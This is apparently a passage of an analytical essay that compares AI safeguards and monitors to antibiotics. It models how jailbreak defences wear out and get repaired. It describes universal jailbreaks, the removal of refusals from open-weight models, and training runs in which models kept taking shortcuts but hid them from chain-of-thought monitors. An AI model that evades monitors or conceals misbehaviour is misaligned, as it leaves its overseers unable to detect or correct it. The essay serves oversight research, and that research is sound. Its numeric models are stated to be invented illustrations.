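[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of records required grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. With β at 5%, going from 1,000 questions to a million raises the first factor by about 70%. The budget for disagreements has a much larger effect. Where the square root applies, a hundred times as many disagreements require ten times as many records. A holdout of *n* records can therefore support a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, provided that the number of disagreements grows more slowly than *n*².

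The guarantee is far too cautious to use as a practical limit. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 17 million records for a budget of ten disagreements over 1,000 questions, with answers within 10 percentage points and 95% confidence. Their experiment used looser settings, and 10,000 holdout records were enough to prevent the false 63%.

A stricter limit applies when the questioner is an adversary who knows the population the data came from and wants an accurate answer to every question. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer more than about *n*² such questions. Thresholdout avoids this limit because it gives detailed answers only when a result fails the check. Blum and Hardt designed a related method for contest leaderboards, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014),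 an earlier paper by the same team.

When a defence weakens because attackers learn from it, its owner may be able to use it just as often but reveal less each time. Antibiotics offer no comparable way to reduce depletion without reducing use, because concealing a drug does not stop it from selecting for resistance.

### Wear and repair together

A simple model can combine attackers who learn with defenders who make repairs. It is an illustration that comes from no published study, and its numbers are invented. Let *v* be the share of attacks that a defence blocks, *a* the rate of wear from exposure to attackers, and *p* the rate of repair:

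dv/dt = (1 − v)(p − a·v)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a loss of a·v(1 − v) and a gain of p(1 − v). The loss is greatest when half of attacks succeed, because there are then many working methods to copy and many blocked attackers who want to copy them. With the gain term, repairs close a fixed proportion of the remaining gap each month. Without repair, *p* is zero and the equation has the same form as that for an antibiotic without a fitness cost.

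If *a* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.15 a month, the defence settles where *p* − *a·v* = 0, so *v* = 0.15/0.2 = 75%. Doubling exposure halves *v* to 37.5%.

| Wear per month | Repair per month | Share of attacks blocked in the long run | Months to fall from 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 75% | 55 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 75% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 100% | Never |

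Doubling exposure also shortens the time before the decline from more than four years to ten months. As long as most attacks still fail, the share that succeed grows at roughly the rate a − p, which rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A defence that seems stable because repair nearly keeps up with wear can therefore fail quickly after a moderate increase in exposure. In the fourth row, doubling the rate of repair would restore the long-run level without reducing exposure.

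Repair, which somebody has to pay for, resembles the fitness cost of resistance because both restore effectiveness lost through use. But a fitness cost restores very little once few susceptible bacteria are left, whereas a defender can repair a system that has failed completely. The model can therefore settle between complete success and complete failure.

The user cost of exposure depends on how quickly repair undoes the damage. Suppose *v* has settled at 75% and the defence faces 1,000 attacks a month. An extra disclosure that lowers *v* by one percentage point lets through ten more attacks in the first month. The effect fades by about 5% a month, so about 200 extra attacks get through in total. If the owner would rather pay for faster repair than accept those 200 attacks, rationing the defence is the wrong response.

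In the equation, repair does not depend on attack, but defenders learn from being attacked. If repair were instead 0.05 a month plus half the rate of wear, then at a wear rate of 0.2 it would still be 0.15, and the defence would still block 75% of attacks. Doubling exposure would then raise repair to 0.25, and *v* would fall only to 62.5%. If defenders learned at least as much from each attack as attackers did, more exposure would never reduce *v* in the long run, and keeping the defence out of use could weaken it.

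The smooth curve also leaves out sudden failures, such as one person finding a flaw and publishing it the same day. On that curve, as in the antibiotic equation, a defence that starts out perfect stays perfect forever. For a defence with a single weak point, the monthly chance of discovery would be more useful than a rate of wear.

Even *v* can mislead, because attackers choose whether to attack. Suppose a defence faces 1,000 attacks a month and blocks 900. If 800 of the unsuccessful attackers give up, it then blocks 100 of the remaining 200. The blocked share has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the same 100 attacks succeed each month and the defence is no worse than before.

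## Does the model fit the safeguards on AI systems?

AI companies use several kinds of safeguard to stop people from misusing their models, for example to get help with a biological weapon. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. Many also run classifiers, separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. After release, companies look for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers all of these, along with "trusted access", which limits some capabilities to users the company has approved.

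A jailbreak is a method of getting round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. This shows that the safeguards are imperfect, but not that use wears them out, because a safeguard that experts can always get round is not necessarily getting weaker.

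### An analogy without equations

*Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Chassang (2026), makes the fullest comparison with antibiotic resistance. It deals with AI agents that learn to evade human control, rather than people who misuse a model. An agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can learn to get round them. What it learns can then spread to other agents through files, prompts or code, much as plasmids carry resistance genes between bacteria. Laboratories that run experiments under weak security therefore impose an externality on everyone else. Chassang also suggests keeping some of the strongest models out of wide use, as doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve, so that rogue agents have no chance to adapt to them.

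The economic models have counterparts to the externality and the reserve, but not to the warning about weak safeguards. In the SIS model, a weaker drug lasts longer. Chassang bases the warning on laboratory evidence that doses too low to stop susceptible bacteria still favour resistant ones. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, gave a similar warning about underdosing in 1945. Stewart (2023) discusses Fleming's warning in an earlier comparison, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, which is about how scientists and governments respond to early warnings, not how safeguards wear out.

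Chassang makes the analogy in prose, not in the paper's formal model, which describes a farming economy where AI agents decide how much of their output to share with people and selfish agents expand faster. No published model appears to treat AI safeguards as a stock and derive how fast use depletes it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) instead compares AI safeguards to the arms race between attackers and defenders in computer security. An arms race has no stock to ration, and the remedy is to build better defences.

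### Ten minutes or seven hours

AISI tested the safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. In the earlier model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new method, about 40 times the effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

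Newer safeguards were harder to defeat, whereas depletion alone would make them easier to defeat. But the comparison is between two systems, so it can't show whether either safeguard weakened while it was in use. To test that, researchers would have to attack the same unrepaired safeguard with the same effort at different times.

The expert needed only 10 minutes because they could look up a weakness that somebody else had already found, which suggests how a safeguard could become less effective over time. If one person spends seven hours inventing a method and then publishes it, the next may also need only minutes. The loss comes from attackers learning and copying methods, and has little to do with how many requests the safeguard has screened. Attackers learn almost nothing when a classifier checks a million homework questions.

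Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer does most of the searching, the relevant measure is the cost of running it.

A safeguard's effectiveness is harder to measure than an antibiotic's *w*, because the result depends on which attacks the testers try. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much a system's safety drops when testers add jailbreaks to their prompts, and warns that systems with similar safety scores on ordinary prompts can differ greatly under attack. For example, two systems might both respond safely to 95% of ordinary prompts, but one might fall to 90% under attack and the other to 50%. In November 2026 AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attacks can also make tests of monitors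 misleading.

### How quickly can companies repair a weakness?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Some safeguards make this fairly easy. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes filters that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can update by editing a written list of the kinds of harm to prevent. Replacing a failing antibiotic is far slower and more expensive.

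There seem to be no public figures on how long a typical repair takes. This is a serious gap, because in the wear-and-repair model the rate of repair largely determines whether a defence settles at a high or a low level. Part of the delay comes before the repair starts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company. If a company needs one week to fix a weakness but hears about it after 13 weeks, the weakness stays open for 14 weeks, and better reporting would shorten that time far more than faster engineering.

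A repair may also block one method and leave others open. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* notes that even bloggers have developed and maintained working jailbreaks. For this reason, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends continually updating a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A newly discovered jailbreak can undermine the argument even if the company has changed nothing, much as a hospital's resistance figures can go out of date.

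### Does one company's weakness affect the others?

A safeguard belongs to a common stock only if attacks developed against one company's model also work on other companies' models, which is the equivalent of cross-resistance. If they don't, each company has its own stock and bears the loss when attackers learn to defeat its safeguards.

The evidence suggests that the effectiveness of AI safeguards is partly a shared resource. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems, while others resist them and take specialists many hours to break. Public methods therefore threaten several systems at once, but a company can protect its own system against them. AISI also compared how often attacks from a public competition succeeded on different models, but these averages don't show whether a method invented for one company's model works on another's. A direct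 test would try each new method on every other company's model before any company had fixed the weakness.

The amount of carry-over determines how much of the damage a company would ignore. In the previous section's example, an extra disclosure let through about 200 more attacks. If the company has four rivals of the same size and the disclosed method works 30% as well against each of them, the rivals suffer 240 more attacks in total, which the first company has no reason to count. If nothing carries over, the rivals suffer no extra attacks.

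Even with no carry-over, companies might do too little to safeguard their systems, because most victims of a successful attack are outside the company. But that is an ordinary externality, like smoke from a factory. A government could address it by making each company liable for the harm, without needing companies to agree on how to share a resource.

Attackers can also choose the least protected model. If two equally capable models block 99% and 20% of attacks, anyone planning harm will use the one that blocks 20%. The stronger safeguard is as effective as before, but it protects the public less than its 99% block rate suggests. A minimum standard for every sufficiently capable model would help, but a limit on use would not.

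### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards at any time. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. AISI reports that users can then remove the trained refusals cheaply and switch off any separate monitors. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control.

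The rate of repair in the wear-and-repair model is then zero. Even the gradual loss it predicts is too optimistic, because one person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy with everyone else. The developer therefore can't choose how fast to use up this stock, only whether to release the weights.

One possible exception is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the harmful skill. AISI describes early evidence that this can work without removing useful skills, but says its precision and effectiveness in practice are unclear. If it works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains much less, because the model doesn't have the knowledge the refusals were protecting.

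Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models matter. AISI cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an unprotected model matches a protected one in a dangerous skill, attackers have little reason to jailbreak the protected one. AISI therefore presents strong safeguards as a way to give governments and others time to prepare, an "adaptation buffer".

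A short horizon reduces the user cost. Of the 200 extra attacks in the example, only about 50 would happen in the first six months. If the safeguard stops mattering after that, a disclosure does about a quarter as much damage as originally calculated. Like a drug firm whose patent is about to expire, the company has little reason to save effectiveness for later.

### When a check becomes part of training

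The closest parallel to the way antibiotics select for resistance occurs inside AI companies, without any human attacker. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI model read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that this can be far more effective at catching cheating on programming tasks than watching only the model's actions.

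Developers could also use the monitor in training by penalising the model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating. The penalty discourages only the cheating that the monitor can see, much as a drug removes susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones. In OpenAI's experiments, a little of this training made models more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating but hid it.

In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this example to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, language about shortcuts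 became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The table combines these figures, starting from 100 shortcuts. It is approximate because it relies on the assumption that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
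| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The monitor's effectiveness, defined as the share of shortcuts it could catch by reading, fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The odds that a shortcut went unmentioned rose about 4.5-fold. On this calculation, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only a tenth, while language about them fell by 61%, perhaps because the model wrote about them more briefly. A developer who looked only at the language would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

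Such language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to fall. But one small run is too little to estimate a general rate of depletion, which probably depends on the size of the penalty and on how easily the model can do the task without writing about it.

Reading a model's reasoning does not change the model, so a developer can use this check without depleting it, unlike a doctor prescribing an antibiotic. The user cost arises only when the results affect training, which can happen indirectly. A developer who keeps revising the training until the monitor finds nothing is also selecting for whatever the monitor misses, like a researcher who keeps testing a program on the same holdout data.

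### Losses that restraint would not prevent

Keeping the monitor out of training may not be enough to keep it effective. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of this ability, which were how well models perform without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write in it. Better base models and some design changes improved performance without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase models' control over their written reasoning.

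OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way, although it calls both measures imperfect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports pre-release findings that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Like a secret software flaw, this check can therefore lose its value even while nobody uses it. That favours reading the reasoning as much as possible now, since reading it does not weaken the check. It does not justify training against the reasoning, which would speed up the loss.

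Such losses can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist. Hospitals that never tested for resistance would likewise fail to notice it.

### Does exposure make safeguards stronger?

Exposure to attack can also improve a safeguard. AISI says its joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses and led to repairs. It attributes recent progress partly to companies putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies describes attackers and defenders as evolving together, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve.

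However, attacks seem to strengthen safeguards only when a company is ready to pay for repairs. The public can attack a model's safeguards in any area, yet AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably safer either, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into them.

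Much of this benefit doesn't require wide deployment. Hired testers can show a company its weaknesses without telling anyone who would exploit them. The public also tries methods the testers didn't think of, but the company learns from these only if it can see them. It can examine suspicious requests to a model it runs on its own computers, but not what people do with downloaded weights. So attackers may learn as much from a released model as from a hosted one, while the company learns far less.

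Testing carries some risk too, since a method a tester invents could leak. Chassang compares this with research that deliberately breeds resistant microbes, and argues that experiments to bypass safeguards need oversight in proportion to the capabilities they could produce.

### Which decisions could the model inform?

The common-pool model helps in deciding whom to tell about a weakness. If a method works on only one hosted AI model, its discoverer can tell the company that hosts it and wait for the repair. If the method may also work on other companies' models, telling only one company leaves the others exposed, especially once the repair gives attackers a clue. If a model's weights are already public, the weakness won't be repaired, so publishing the details helps attackers for as long as people use the model, though it may also help developers protect the next one.

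The wear-and-repair equation can also be used to estimate the benefit of staged release, in which a company first gives a model to a limited group. Suppose repair is 0.15 a month, and wear is 0.04 a month during a six-month trial and 0.4 after full release. If 1% of attacks succeed at the start, about 0.5% succeed at the end of the trial. The success rate then reaches 10% nearly 13 months after full release, compared with 10 months without a trial. The trial therefore delays the decline by less than three months beyond its own six months. If the company also used the trial to find ways to double its rate of repair, the success rate would take nearly three years after full release to reach 10%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a staged release helps much more if the company spends the time improving its repairs.

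The case for keeping some checks out of training is stronger, because training against a check does select for failures that the check misses. A developer with several independent monitors could train against one and keep the others for detection only. This would work only if the monitors rely on different signs of misbehaviour. Two monitors that look for the same clues in the same reasoning would probably fail together, like two antibiotics of the same class. The developer would also give up any improvement in behaviour that might come from training lightly against every monitor, so the right number to hold back depends on how much the developer values that improvement compared with detection.

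The antibiotic model is most misleading about what to limit. A planner can preserve a drug by treating fewer patients, but a company that switched off its classifiers for half of its users would preserve very little of the classifiers' effectiveness and leave those users' requests unchecked. A tax on each request would be just as poorly targeted, since nearly all of it would fall on people who teach attackers nothing.
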